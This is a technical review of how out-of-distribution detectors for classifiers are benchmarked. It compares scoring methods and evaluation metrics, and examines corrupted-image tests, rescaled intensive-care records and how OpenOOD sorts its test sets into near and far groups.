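# Benchmarking out-of-distribution detection under realistic shifts

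## What a test of out-of-distribution detection measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike a machine-learning model's training data. In most of the literature, the model is an image classifier, a neural network that gives every picture one label from a fixed list, along with a probability, even if the picture shows something not on the list. A detector runs alongside the classifier and gives each input an OOD score. Here, a higher score always means that the input is more likely OOD. If the score is below a threshold, the system accepts the input as in-distribution (ID) and keeps the classifier's label. Otherwise, it flags the input and typically discards the label or refers the input to a person.

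A classifier's own probability is not a reliable substitute for a detector, because classifiers are often confident about inputs unlike their training data. For *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical imaging benchmarks, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to name the instruments in videos of gallbladder removal from a single hospital, then ran it on frames from robotic kidney surgery on pigs. The mean probability of its "Grasper" answers was 79.07% on the familiar footage and 94.04% on the pig footage.

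To test a detector, a researcher scores two sets of inputs, ID inputs that the classifier has not seen and inputs that count as OOD, and measures how well the scores separate them. The result depends heavily on what goes into the second set. A semantic shift changes what the picture shows, especially by introducing classes absent from training. A covariate shift changes how the picture looks or how it was recorded, but not its correct label. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large image benchmark, illustrates both with a classifier trained only on animals. A car is a semantic shift, and a blurry photograph of a dog is a covariate shift.

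They also offer a formal definition, having found none in earlier work. Roughly, a distribution is OOD when almost all of its probability falls where the training distribution has next to none. Read literally, this would seem to take in the blurry dogs too, if no training photograph was blurry. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless count them as ID, because "dog" is on the list. So "OOD" means little until a benchmark's authors have said whether they go by the label or by the look of the input. (Many also sort their OOD test sets into near and far groups, by criteria that vary.)

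### Four scores

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Maximum softmax probability* is the largest of these probabilities. It is the oldest of the four scores here, and the baseline that Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tried to improve on in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. A high value suggests a familiar input, so the OOD score is one minus the maximum softmax probability.

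*Energy* is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Large logits mean low energy and hence a low OOD score. Energy keeps some information that softmax discards. For example, adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

The other two scores use features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. For the *Mahalanobis distance*, one fits a Gaussian (a multi-dimensional bell curve) to the training features of each class and measures how far the new input lies from the nearest class centre, scaled by how widely the training data spread in each direction. The *nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance from the new input's features to those of the k-th closest training example, for some chosen k. It doesn't require fitting a Gaussian, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the detector has to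 keep the training features in memory.

### Seven inputs and four metrics

Suppose that a test contains four ID inputs, with scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs, with scores 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. No threshold separates them perfectly. A threshold of 0.5 flags one ID input (0.6) and misses one OOD input (0.3). Raising the threshold above 0.6 removes the false alarm but still misses the OOD input at 0.3. Lowering it below 0.3 catches that input but also flags a second ID input (0.4).

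AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all thresholds. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5. In the example, four ID inputs and three OOD inputs make 12 pairs. The OOD inputs at 0.7 and 0.9 score higher than all four ID inputs, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two, so the OOD input scores higher in 10 of the 12 pairs and AUROC is 0.833.

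AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, with one class chosen as "positive", the one to find. AUPR-Out treats OOD as positive. It is calculated by going down the list from the highest score and recording the precision at each OOD input, which is the share of inputs so far that are OOD. The precision is 1 at scores 0.9 and 0.7, and 3/5 at 0.3 because two ID inputs rank above that OOD input. The mean of the three, called average precision, is a standard estimate of the area and equals (1 + 1 + 3/5)/3 = 0.867. AUPR-In treats ID as positive and starts from the lowest score, which gives (1 + 1 + 3/4 + 4/5)/4 = 0.888. Both numbers depend on prevalence, the share of the test set that is positive, whereas AUROC does not (*OOD-RL-Bench*, 2026).

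FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at a single threshold, the one that accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only four ID inputs, the threshold must accept all of them to reach 95%, so it is just above 0.6. The OOD input at 0.3 is therefore accepted, and FPR95 is 1/3.

A detector can be very good on one of these metrics and mediocre on another. Liang and colleagues tested the softmax baseline using CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) as ID data and crops from Tiny ImageNet as OOD data. With one of their networks, AUROC was 95.3% but FPR95 was 34.7%, so a threshold that accepted 95% of the ID images also accepted about a third of the OOD images.

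### Which class is positive

The definition of FPR95 above treats ID as the positive class, as do Liang and colleagues and a paper on welding, *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025). *What Information Matters?* (2026), on graph data, treats OOD as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the toy example, that threshold must be low enough to catch the OOD input at 0.3, so it also flags the ID inputs at 0.4 and 0.6. FPR95 is then 1/2 instead of 1/3 for the same detector and the same inputs.

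Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat ID as the positive class, some treat OOD as positive, and some never state a choice. They list the first version of OpenOOD among the papers with ID as positive, but Zhang and colleagues make OOD positive in version 1.5. Gutbrod and colleagues mix the two conventions, calling OOD positive but setting the FPR95 threshold where 95% of ID inputs pass. FPR95 values from different papers may therefore measure different quantities. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) avoids some of this confusion by explicitly making OOD positive and reporting the share of OOD inputs caught at a stated rate of false alarms.

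The two versions also need different data to set the threshold. Accepting 95% of ID inputs takes only ID data, so the same threshold works for every OOD test set, and an engineer could set it before deployment. A threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs has to be set with OOD data and changes with each test set. This seems a good reason to prefer the first version.

AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, provided that the score changes sign along with the labels. AUPR can differ, so a method may appear to improve detection when out-of-distribution images are the positive class (AUPR-Out) but not when in-distribution images are (AUPR-In). Liang and colleagues proposed ODIN, which divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and slightly alters each image to raise its top probability. For one network tested on CIFAR-10 against shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, ODIN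 raised AUPR-Out from 89.9% to 93.6% but lowered AUPR-In from 89.7% to 89.0%.

### The threshold objection to AUROC

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that a high AUROC is little indication of how hard that threshold will be to choose. An AUROC of 100% means only that at least one threshold separates the two test sets. They simulated two detectors that both reach 100% and that no standard metric can distinguish. In one, ID scores cluster near 0 and OOD scores near 1, so almost any threshold works. In the other, the two groups are next to each other in the middle of the scale, so a slightly misplaced threshold causes many errors.

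They also object that benchmarks treat each pairing of an in-distribution (ID) set with an out-of-distribution (OOD) set as a separate task, often with its own threshold. To show the problem, they tested ODIN with CIFAR-10 as the ID set and several OOD sets. With the best threshold for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, ODIN wrongly rejected 18.51% of CIFAR-10 and missed 18.51% of SVHN. With a single threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10, it missed 4.30% of Tiny ImageNet and 50.92% of SVHN.

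They propose another metric, the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), which uses two curves plotted against the threshold from 0 to 1. The first shows the share of ID inputs flagged, which falls as the threshold rises. The second shows the share of OOD inputs missed, which rises. AUTC is the average of the areas under the two curves. Zero is perfect, 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means the detector gives every ID input the highest score and every OOD input the lowest. The two simulated detectors with perfect AUROC get 5.2% and 42.7%. In the toy example the areas are 0.325 and 0.367, so AUTC is 0.346.

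Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge several limits of AUTC. It assumes scores between 0 and 1, its value can change if the scores are transformed, and it weights misses and false alarms equally unless the formula is changed. It also encourages scores near 0 or 1, which is a problem if the score should also serve as a calibrated probability.

A worse problem is that AUTC depends only on the mean scores, so it can be the same for two detectors even if one separates ID from OOD inputs much better. The area under the falling curve is the mean ID score, and the area under the rising curve is one minus the mean OOD score. AUTC therefore equals (1 − gap)/2, where the gap is the mean OOD score minus the mean ID score. For example, suppose one detector gives every ID input 0.2 and every OOD input 0.6. A second gives half the ID inputs 0 and the other half 0.4, and gives half the OOD inputs 0.3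 and the other half 0.9. Both have an AUTC of 0.3, but the first makes no errors at a threshold of 0.5, while the second makes errors at every threshold and has an AUROC of 0.75.

What can be said for AUROC, then? Mostly that ranking and threshold are separate problems, and that ranking is the one a benchmark can measure. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, go back to a classical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The ideal OOD score is the likelihood ratio: how probable the input is under the OOD distribution, divided by how probable it is under the ID distribution. No other score catches more OOD inputs at any given rate of false alarms. A clinic that dreads misses and a photo app that dreads false alarms would therefore want the same score with different thresholds. (In practice nobody knows the OOD distribution, and each test set has a different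 ideal ratio, so the lemma helps less with finding one score for everything.)

The width of a gap between scores also depends partly on arbitrary units. Halving every score in the toy example, along with the threshold, changes no decisions and leaves AUROC, both AUPRs and FPR95 the same, but it raises AUTC from 0.346 to 0.423. Energy and the two distances have no natural 0-to-1 scale, so a tester would have to invent one, and AUTC would partly depend on that choice.

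The real-data comparison by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues gives AUROC some support as well. Besides ODIN they tested SNGP, a network with an approximate Gaussian process as its output layer. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC and ODIN the better AUROC:

| OOD set: Tiny ImageNet | ODIN | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 99.11% | 97.38% |
| AUTC (lower is better) | 33.57% | 26.42% |
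| OOD missed when 95% of ID passes | 4.30% | 14.11% |
| OOD missed, threshold tuned on CIFAR-100 | 0.46% | 3.19% |
| ID flagged, threshold tuned on CIFAR-100 | 19.56% | 16.22% |

At the threshold fixed on ID data, ODIN misses less than a third as many OOD inputs as SNGP, and AUROC also favors ODIN. This agreement is not too surprising, since the error rate at that threshold is a point on the ROC curve. With thresholds tuned on a separate OOD set, CIFAR-100, each detector makes more of one kind of error and fewer of the other, and neither is clearly better. Two models provide limited evidence for choosing between metrics, but these results don't suggest that a better AUTC leads to a safer threshold.

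Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, found a similar problem with detectors that mark defective pixels in photographs of manufactured objects. They share the objection to AUROC, and averaged the difference between the share of defective pixels flagged and the share of normal pixels flagged over the whole range of thresholds. This measure is equivalent to AUTC, which equals (1 − their figure)/2. Among ten models on the VisA dataset, the one this measure ranked first was ninth by AUROC, and Zhang and Du found that the measure's rankings poorly matched how good the defect maps looked. They attribute this to thresholds that nobody would use, where a detector flags nearly everything or nearly nothing. They therefore propose averaging the difference only over a range of plausible thresholds, which they derive from the scores of normal pixels. Halving all the scores would not change the result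 of this version, though stretching them unevenly still could. The evidence that this version ranks models better consists largely of defect maps judged by eye.

The part of the objection that concerns deployment can be addressed without a new area-under-the-curve metric. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues themselves advise reporting both error rates at one threshold, fixed on ID data or a separate validation set and kept the same for every OOD test set. ODIN had an AUROC of 89.90% on SVHN, but at a fixed threshold it accepted half of the house-number images as ID.

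## Corrupted images and rescaled records: what synthetic shifts test

CIFAR-10-C is a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in 2019, along with the larger ImageNet-C, to measure how well classifiers cope with poor-quality images. It contains each of the 10,000 test photographs under 19 types of synthetic corruption at five severities, for a total of 950,000 images. *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou, 2022) lists four types that add noise, five that add blur, and four that imitate snow, frost, fog and spatter. The other six change the brightness, contrast or saturation, warp the picture, pixelate it, or compress it as a JPEG file.

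Such sets are easy to make, since nobody has to take or label a new photograph. The damage is graded, so a tester can see how much it takes before a detector reacts. Each damaged image also has the same content as its clean original, so any difference between their OOD scores comes from the damage. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this a "controlled environment". They say researchers generally use such sets to check calibration, meaning whether a classifier's probabilities match its accuracy. The clean photograph's label still applies to the damaged image, so the classifier's predictions can be marked right or wrong.

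The right answer is less clear for OOD detection, because a blurred dog is still a dog. A detector meant to notice a dirty lens should flag the picture, but for one meant to catch animals that the classifier never learned, flagging it is a false alarm. Full-spectrum tests, which come later, take the second view. Mukhoti and colleagues count both the blurred dog and the unknown animal as OOD, but in separate categories. Other researchers have had to choose between the two views, and their choices differ.

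### Corrupted images as ID

Khazaie and colleagues treat the blurred image of a dog as in-distribution. They thought existing benchmarks rewarded detectors for accepting only a narrow range of images as in-distribution, so they built three test sets with more variety. CIFAR-10-R contains the 10,000 original test images, the 950,000 corrupted versions, and 50,000 versions that they rotated, flipped, cropped or recoloured. CIFAR-100-R has the same design, with 100 classes grouped into 20. ImageNet-30-R applies the design to 3,000 photographs in 30 classes, giving 303,000 images in total.

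In each test, one class is ID and all the others are OOD. If dogs are the ID class, the detector must accept both clean and corrupted images of dogs and flag images of cats. The OOD score is the nearest-neighbour distance, computed on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Khazaie and colleagues repeat the test for every class and average the AUROCs.

On CIFAR-10, the corruptions lowered ResNet-152 (a large convolutional network) from 89.46% to 70.50% and the best network, a large vision transformer called ViT-L/16, from 99.31% to 92.61%. On ImageNet-30, the same transformer fell only from 99.96% to 99.92%. That may reflect its training more than the detector, since the 30 classes are a subset of ImageNet.

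A smaller experiment used only airplanes and one alteration, a 90-degree rotation. The detector CSI is trained to treat altered copies of familiar images as OOD, which this test counts as a mistake. Its score dropped from 89.82% to 52.12%.

Khazaie and colleagues summarise such drops in a *Generalizability Score*, the AUROC on the new set minus the AUROC on the original one. Their written definition reverses the subtraction, but their tables use this version. A negative score means that the alterations lowered the AUROC.

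The Generalizability Score is the difference between two AUROCs, so it ignores how high they are. A detector that guesses at random gets a perfect score of zero, and a detector that improves can get a worse score. Khazaie and colleagues divided each feature vector by its length to make the features more stable. With ResNet-50, this raised AUROC on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 82.48% to 84.06%, but raised it more on the clean ones, from 90.19% to 95.00%, so the Generalizability Score fell from −7.71 to −10.94. It seems safer to report the two AUROCs.

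The design also has a gap, because Khazaie and colleagues define the sets so that only the ID images are altered. The detector therefore has to tell altered images of dogs from clean images of cats, whereas a dirty camera lens would blur both.

### Corrupted images as OOD

BROAD, a benchmark by Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, makes the opposite choice. Its ID data are ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and a detector is supposed to flag anything unusual. Twelve datasets cover five types of shift:

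- new classes, from three existing datasets
- adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes computed to make a classifier err
- pictures of ImageNet classes made by two image generators
- four corruptions from ImageNet-C (defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness), all at the highest severity
- 2,000 photographs that show at least two ImageNet classes at once, so that no single label is correct

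These are some of the AUROCs for a vision transformer, in percent:

| Shift type | Maximum softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis, last layer | Mahalanobis, all layers | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 90.56 | 95.52 | 97.38 | 89.17 | 94.97 |
| Adversarial attacks | 58.45 | 59.72 | 74.75 | 85.64 | 82.67 |
| Generated images | 64.78 | 65.91 | 68.98 | 72.45 | 78.45 |
| Corruptions | 78.62 | 83.83 | 83.29 | 95.55 | 92.76 |
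| Several classes | 71.93 | 71.27 | 63.41 | 26.06 | 73.27 |
| Average | 72.87 | 75.25 | 77.56 | 73.77 | 84.42 |

The Mahalanobis distance averaged over all layers is the best single detector for corruptions. It does much worse than guessing on photographs with several classes, so a good result on corruptions is poor evidence of how well a detector handles other shifts. Guille-Escuret and colleagues' own ensemble models how eight detectors' scores normally vary together on familiar images and flags unusual combinations. It has the best result for two of the five shift types and is within three points of the best for the other three.

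One detector could get 100% AUROC on both BROAD and CIFAR-10-R, even though they appear to require opposite behaviour. Suppose it scored clean images of known classes below 0.3, damaged ones between 0.3 and 0.6, and new classes above 0.6. It would perfectly separate damaged images from clean ones, and new classes from known ones. The conflict appears only when someone picks a threshold, which AUROC doesn't involve. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the blurred dog, while 0.6 would accept it.

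One option is to flag only the corrupted images that the classifier gets wrong. Guille-Escuret and colleagues also tested this version, comparing those images with clean images that the classifier got right. This change made the most difference for brightness, the mildest of the four corruptions. ResNet-50 still classified 55.64% of the brightened images correctly, compared with 74.2% of clean ones. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 70.32% when every brightened image counted as OOD, and 92.76% when only the misclassified ones did.

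I'd call the second number more relevant to safety, if it weren't for what the comparison leaves out.

 Brightened images that the classifier still got right belong to neither group, so the result shows nothing about false alarms on them.

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, build the same idea into the OOD score itself. Their method needs the classifier's probability for its predicted class, f, and an estimate of how the training density p changes around an input, which they take from a diffusion model (a type of image generator). The score is

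Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

where ∇ is the gradient and Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. With an exact p, and under mild conditions, this averages zero over the training distribution. Over a test distribution q it averages minus the mean of ∇f · ∇log(q/p). The second gradient describes the shift and the first describes what the classifier is sensitive to, so a shift in directions that the classifier ignores adds nothing. On handwritten digits, the score stayed near zero when Kozyra and Reinert moved the digits sideways, which did not affect accuracy. It rose when they rotated the digits and accuracy fell.

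Kozyra and Reinert used CIFAR-10-C seven years after its release, as one of four groups of test data in their CIFAR-10 experiments. They call it a synthetic benchmark and do not present it as realistic covariate shift, although their introduction mentions changes in sensors and preprocessing as shifts that happen in deployment. All ten methods did badly on it, with AUROC ranging from 54.0% to 62.6%. Energy scored highest, and TASTE reached 61.9%. On conventional OOD datasets such as house numbers and textures, energy reached 85.2% and TASTE 76.5%.

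These low numbers are hard to interpret. The AUROC treats every corrupted image as OOD, including any that the classifier still gets right, but TASTE is designed to ignore harmless changes, so a miss could be a failure or the intended behaviour. Averaging over all corruption types also hides large differences between them. In BROAD, energy with ResNet-50 averaged 91.14% over the four corruptions, but scored 97.86% on noise and 75.78% on brightness.

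### Rescaled patient records

Artificial and natural shifts are hard to compare on images because the two usually come from different benchmarks. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) tested both on the same patients, using two public collections of intensive-care records, eICU (54,826 patients after filtering) and MIMIC-IV (18,180). Their classifiers used data from the first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether a patient would die in hospital.

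They made OOD data in three ways:

- **Rescaling.** They multiplied one feature of an ID record by 10, 100 or 1,000, and averaged the results over 100 choices of feature.
- **Splitting.** They trained on one group of patients and counted the rest as OOD. The ID group was patients over 70 in one test and women in another. They also split eICU by ethnicity and MIMIC-IV by type of admission and by first care unit, with the cardiovascular unit as ID.
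- **Swapping.** They trained on one collection and used the other as OOD, keeping only the variables that both record.

Seven of the detectors model the training data directly. One of them, the autoencoder, is a network that compresses and rebuilds each record and gives a high OOD score to those it rebuilds badly. The other 17 work on top of a trained classifier, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran each with three types of network. The table gives AUROC in percent for the autoencoder and for two detectors on a ResNet adapted to tabular data.

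| OOD data | eICU: autoencoder | eICU: Mahalanobis | eICU: max. softmax | MIMIC-IV: autoencoder | MIMIC-IV: Mahalanobis | MIMIC-IV: max. softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature × 10 | 80.5 | 74.4 | 49.4 | 76.4 | 72.4 | 52.2 |
| One feature × 100 | 88.4 | 88.9 | 35.1 | 83.9 | 81.8 | 38.0 |
| One feature × 1,000 | 90.0 | 91.3 | 16.8 | 86.6 | 85.4 | 23.1 |
| Age 70 or under | 50.0 | 51.6 | 47.1 | 56.8 | 55.4 | 53.9 |
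| Men | 51.0 | 50.4 | 53.7 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 46.9 |
| Other care units | – | – | – | 79.4 | 74.0 | 65.0 |
| The other collection | 96.5 | 96.9 | 63.6 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 19.5 |

The results in the softmax columns get worse as the scaling factor grows. At ×1,000 on eICU, the softmax scores rank an altered record as more familiar than an unaltered one about five times out of six. This is probably because simple networks of this kind become linear far from their training data, so a huge input produces huge logits and a probability close to 1. A transformer did better, scoring 71.3% on the same test. Azizmalayeri and colleagues credit its attention mechanism, but in a two-dimensional example they found that the transformer's confidence still grew in some directions.

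The best argument for rescaling tests is that they can show a detector is unsafe even though the shift is unrealistic. A detector is unsafe if it becomes less likely to flag a patient's record as the values in it become impossible.

The tests are much less useful for predicting a detector's performance on real groups of patients. On the age and sex splits, almost every detector is close to guessing, including those that handled rescaling well. On MIMIC-IV, maximum softmax probability with the transformer scored 48.4% at ×10, which would normally rule it out, but it scored 77.6% on the care-unit split, close to the best result of 79.7%. A normalizing flow, which models the training density directly, scored 75.7% at ×1,000 and only 31.8% on the care-unit split.

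Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that detection looks nearly solved for data far from the training set and remains open for data close to it. The conclusion about close data depends on whether these groups should be detectable. A 69-year-old's heart rate and blood pressure can look just like a 71-year-old's, and the authors acknowledge that this overlap may explain the poor results. An AUROC of 50% is also a problem only if the mortality predictions are worse for the younger patients.

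They consider the ×10 results clearer evidence of weakness because the altered record definitely differs from the original at that scale. This is mostly true, but scaling leaves a zero unchanged, and a very small value can stay within the normal range. This may be part of why the best detectors never get much above 91%, even at ×1,000.

The near-perfect results for swapping collections also need some caution. The features include how many times each measurement was recorded, so if one collection's hospitals take readings more often, a detector could separate the two collections without learning anything about the patients.

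### Sensor faults

Some faults multiply a value by a constant. A misplaced decimal point can multiply it by 10, and entering milligrams as grams changes it by a factor of 1,000. A rescaling test is fairly direct evidence about these faults if it changes the record the way the fault would.

The medical benchmark probably doesn't reproduce a real monitor fault. Azizmalayeri and colleagues turn each vital sign into six statistics over seven time windows, or 42 features, and their test multiplies one feature at a time. A monitor that reads ten times too high throughout would multiply 28 of them (the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum in every window) and leave the skewness and the number of readings unchanged. Such a fault might well be easier to detect than the 80.5% at ×10 suggests, but someone would have to simulate it to find out.

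Each fault also needs its own test. With ResNet-50 in BROAD, the Mahalanobis distance computed on the network's first block detected Gaussian noise with an AUROC of 98.34%, but its AUROC for defocus blur was 46.35%, slightly worse than chance. An engineer who tested only noise would not have discovered that the detector fails on out-of-focus images.

A corruption test can show that a detector misses a particular fault and how severe the fault must be before the detector catches it, but not how often the fault occurs or what happens when several things change together, as when a hospital replaces a scanner. The test also relies on the simulation being accurate. Noise added to a finished photograph may not resemble noise from a failing sensor, because the camera's software has already processed the sensor noise. An inexpensive check would be to record a few hundred images with a faulty camera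 and compare their OOD scores with those of the simulated images.

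## OpenOOD: how test sets are labelled near or far

Researchers usually test whether a detector notices new classes by showing it pictures from another dataset. Zhang and colleagues looked at more than 100 papers on OOD detection and on open-set recognition, a closely related task. They found so little agreement about which datasets to use as OOD data that results from different papers were hard to compare. OpenOOD, first released in 2022, is a free code library with standard benchmarks, meant to solve this problem. Version 1.5 covers about 40 methods and divides its OOD test sets into near and far.

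### The protocol

The tester first chooses an ID dataset and splits it. For CIFAR-10, the classifier trains on the 50,000 official training images. Of the 10,000 test images, 1,000 are used to choose a detector's settings (validation) and 9,000 are used for the final test. For ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues split the 50,000 official validation images into 5,000 for validation and 45,000 for the final test. They left the 1.2 million training images unchanged so that people can test existing classifiers.

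The OOD data have three separate roles:

| Role | CIFAR-10 benchmark | ImageNet-1K benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| ID test | 9,000 images | 45,000 images |
| Near-OOD test | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | SSB-hard (49,000 images), NINCO (5,879) |
| Far-OOD test | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| OOD validation | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images in 20 classes | 1,763 OpenImage-O images |
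| OOD training | 597 ImageNet classes | none |

CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 other classes. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Places365 contains scenes. SSB-hard covers 980 classes from ImageNet-21K, which is much larger than ImageNet-1K, and NINCO is a smaller set selected by hand. iNaturalist consists of wildlife photographs, while OpenImage-O comes from a general photo collection. For the CIFAR-10 test, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the ID classes.

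OpenOOD includes validation images because many detectors have adjustable settings, such as k in the nearest-neighbour distance. Some earlier researchers, including Liang and colleagues, chose these settings using the test data, which makes a detector look better than it is. Version 1.5 tries several settings and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on the validation images, whose OOD classes do not appear in the test sets.

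This rule keeps the validation and test classes separate, but the images can still come from the same collection. The CIFAR-10 validation images share a collection with a near test set, while the ImageNet-1K validation images share one with a far test set. Tuning on ImageNet-1K may therefore favor settings that work well on far data.

The OOD training images are for methods that learn from OOD examples, such as Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes on these examples. If the examples include the OOD test classes, the detector only has to recognise classes it was trained on. The first version of OpenOOD had this flaw because it used Tiny ImageNet for both training and testing. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues started with the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and removed 203 related to the CIFAR classes, leaving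 597. They provide no OOD training images for ImageNet-1K because they struggled to find any that didn't overlap with the test sets.

Even when the classes are separate, the training images can closely resemble the test images. Outlier Exposure has the best near-OOD AROC on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, 88.30%, but its far-OOD AUROC is 81.41%, lower than that of several methods that use no OOD examples. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the 597 training classes resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the near sets. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, give much the same explanation for the method's strong results on small benchmarks and report that it struggled on large ones.

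### Near and far results

The table gives AUROC in percent for five detectors. ASH removes a large share of the activations in a late layer of the network before computing the score. The CIFAR-10 results use a ResNet-18 and are averaged over three training runs. The ImageNet-1K results use a pretrained ResNet-50.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
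| Maximum softmax | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

All five do worse on the near sets, by 2 to 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 to 19 on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-OOD detection is still harder and has progressed more slowly. For example, ASH beats maximum softmax probability by 10.5 points on the far ImageNet sets but by only 2.2 on the near ones. They suggest that this is partly because researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far data. But the conclusion also depends on how a dataset is labelled near or far.

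### What "near" means

The first version of *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) says that near sets "only have semantic shift compared with ID datasets", while far sets also differ obviously in style. For example, when the ID data are MNIST digits, the near sets are letters (NotMNIST) and clothes (Fashion-MNIST) on similar backgrounds, and the far sets are textures and photographs.

Version 1.5 uses two other criteria. It groups the CIFAR test sets by "image content and semantics". The near sets show specific objects, such as bottles or apples, as CIFAR-10 does, while the far sets contain digits, patterns or scenes. Zhang and colleagues thought that ImageNet's 1,000 classes were too varied for this approach. They grouped its OOD sets by "the empirical performance of OOD detectors on each OOD data set", so the near sets are the ones on which detectors performed worse.

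These changes moved some datasets from one group to the other. In the first version, the far group for ImageNet contains only Textures, MNIST and SVHN, while the near group contains iNaturalist, OpenImage-O, ImageNet-O and a set of species photographs. In version 1.5, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O are in the far group.

The ranking of detectors also changed. Yang and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour distance had the best near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet of all post-hoc methods, which work on an already trained classifier. It scored 80.8%, compared with 69.3% for maximum softmax probability. In version 1.5 it scores 71.10%, five points below maximum softmax probability, and ranks 15th of the 19 post-hoc methods with an ImageNet result.

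The new labels are only part of the reason, because the datasets in the near group also changed. The old group included ImageNet-O, which was built to fool a ResNet-50 with the softmax detector. That probably lowered the softmax result in the first version, and Zhang and colleagues left ImageNet-O out of version 1.5 because of this kind of bias.

Other papers add to the confusion by using different definitions. In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) first divide OOD data by "the degree of covariate shift from ID data", but later write that recent research groups datasets by "detection difficulty". *COOkeD* (2025) still uses the definition from the first version of OpenOOD. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) traces the term "near OOD" to papers from 2020 and 2021, and describes near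 datasets as usually resembling the training data in both meaning and style.

Two papers can give a dataset the same label for opposite reasons. OpenOOD and *FlowCon* (2024) both label CIFAR-10 as near-OOD when CIFAR-100 is the ID data. OpenOOD does so because CIFAR-10 has new classes in a familiar style, whereas *FlowCon* does so on the grounds that the style changes and the classes stay the same.

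The same pair of datasets can also get different labels. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses the probability that a group of classifiers will mistake an OOD image for a given ID class. A pair is near if the logarithm of this probability is above a cutoff, and far otherwise. For MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothes, the probability is less than one in a thousand, so the pair counts as far. Yang and colleagues call it near because the backgrounds are similar.

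### Is near-OOD harder by construction?

Suppose a researcher tests some detectors on five OOD datasets and calls the two with the lowest AUROCs "near". The near group will then have a lower average AUROC for those detectors, whatever the images show, even if the five datasets are equally hard and their scores differ only by chance. The finding that near-OOD detection is harder on ImageNet-1K is therefore partly circular.

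It isn't entirely circular, because the grouping doesn't determine how large the gap is or whether every detector has one. Every method with results on ImageNet-1K does worse on the near sets, by between 3 and 23 points, though a future detector might not. Zhang and colleagues take the large gaps to mean that the groups differ in difficulty "for all detectors". This is a reasonable check on the labels, but it can't show that the near sets are hard because their classes resemble the ID classes.

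The CIFAR benchmarks test that idea better because their near and far groups are based on content. On CIFAR-10, nearly every method does worse on the near sets. But on CIFAR-100, at least seven of the post-hoc methods do better on them. Maximum softmax probability gets 80.27% on near and 77.76% on far, and the energy score gets 80.91% and 79.77%. The Mahalanobis distance does worse on near, with 58.69% compared to 69.39% on far. So near-OOD isn't reliably harder when the labels are independent of the detectors' results.

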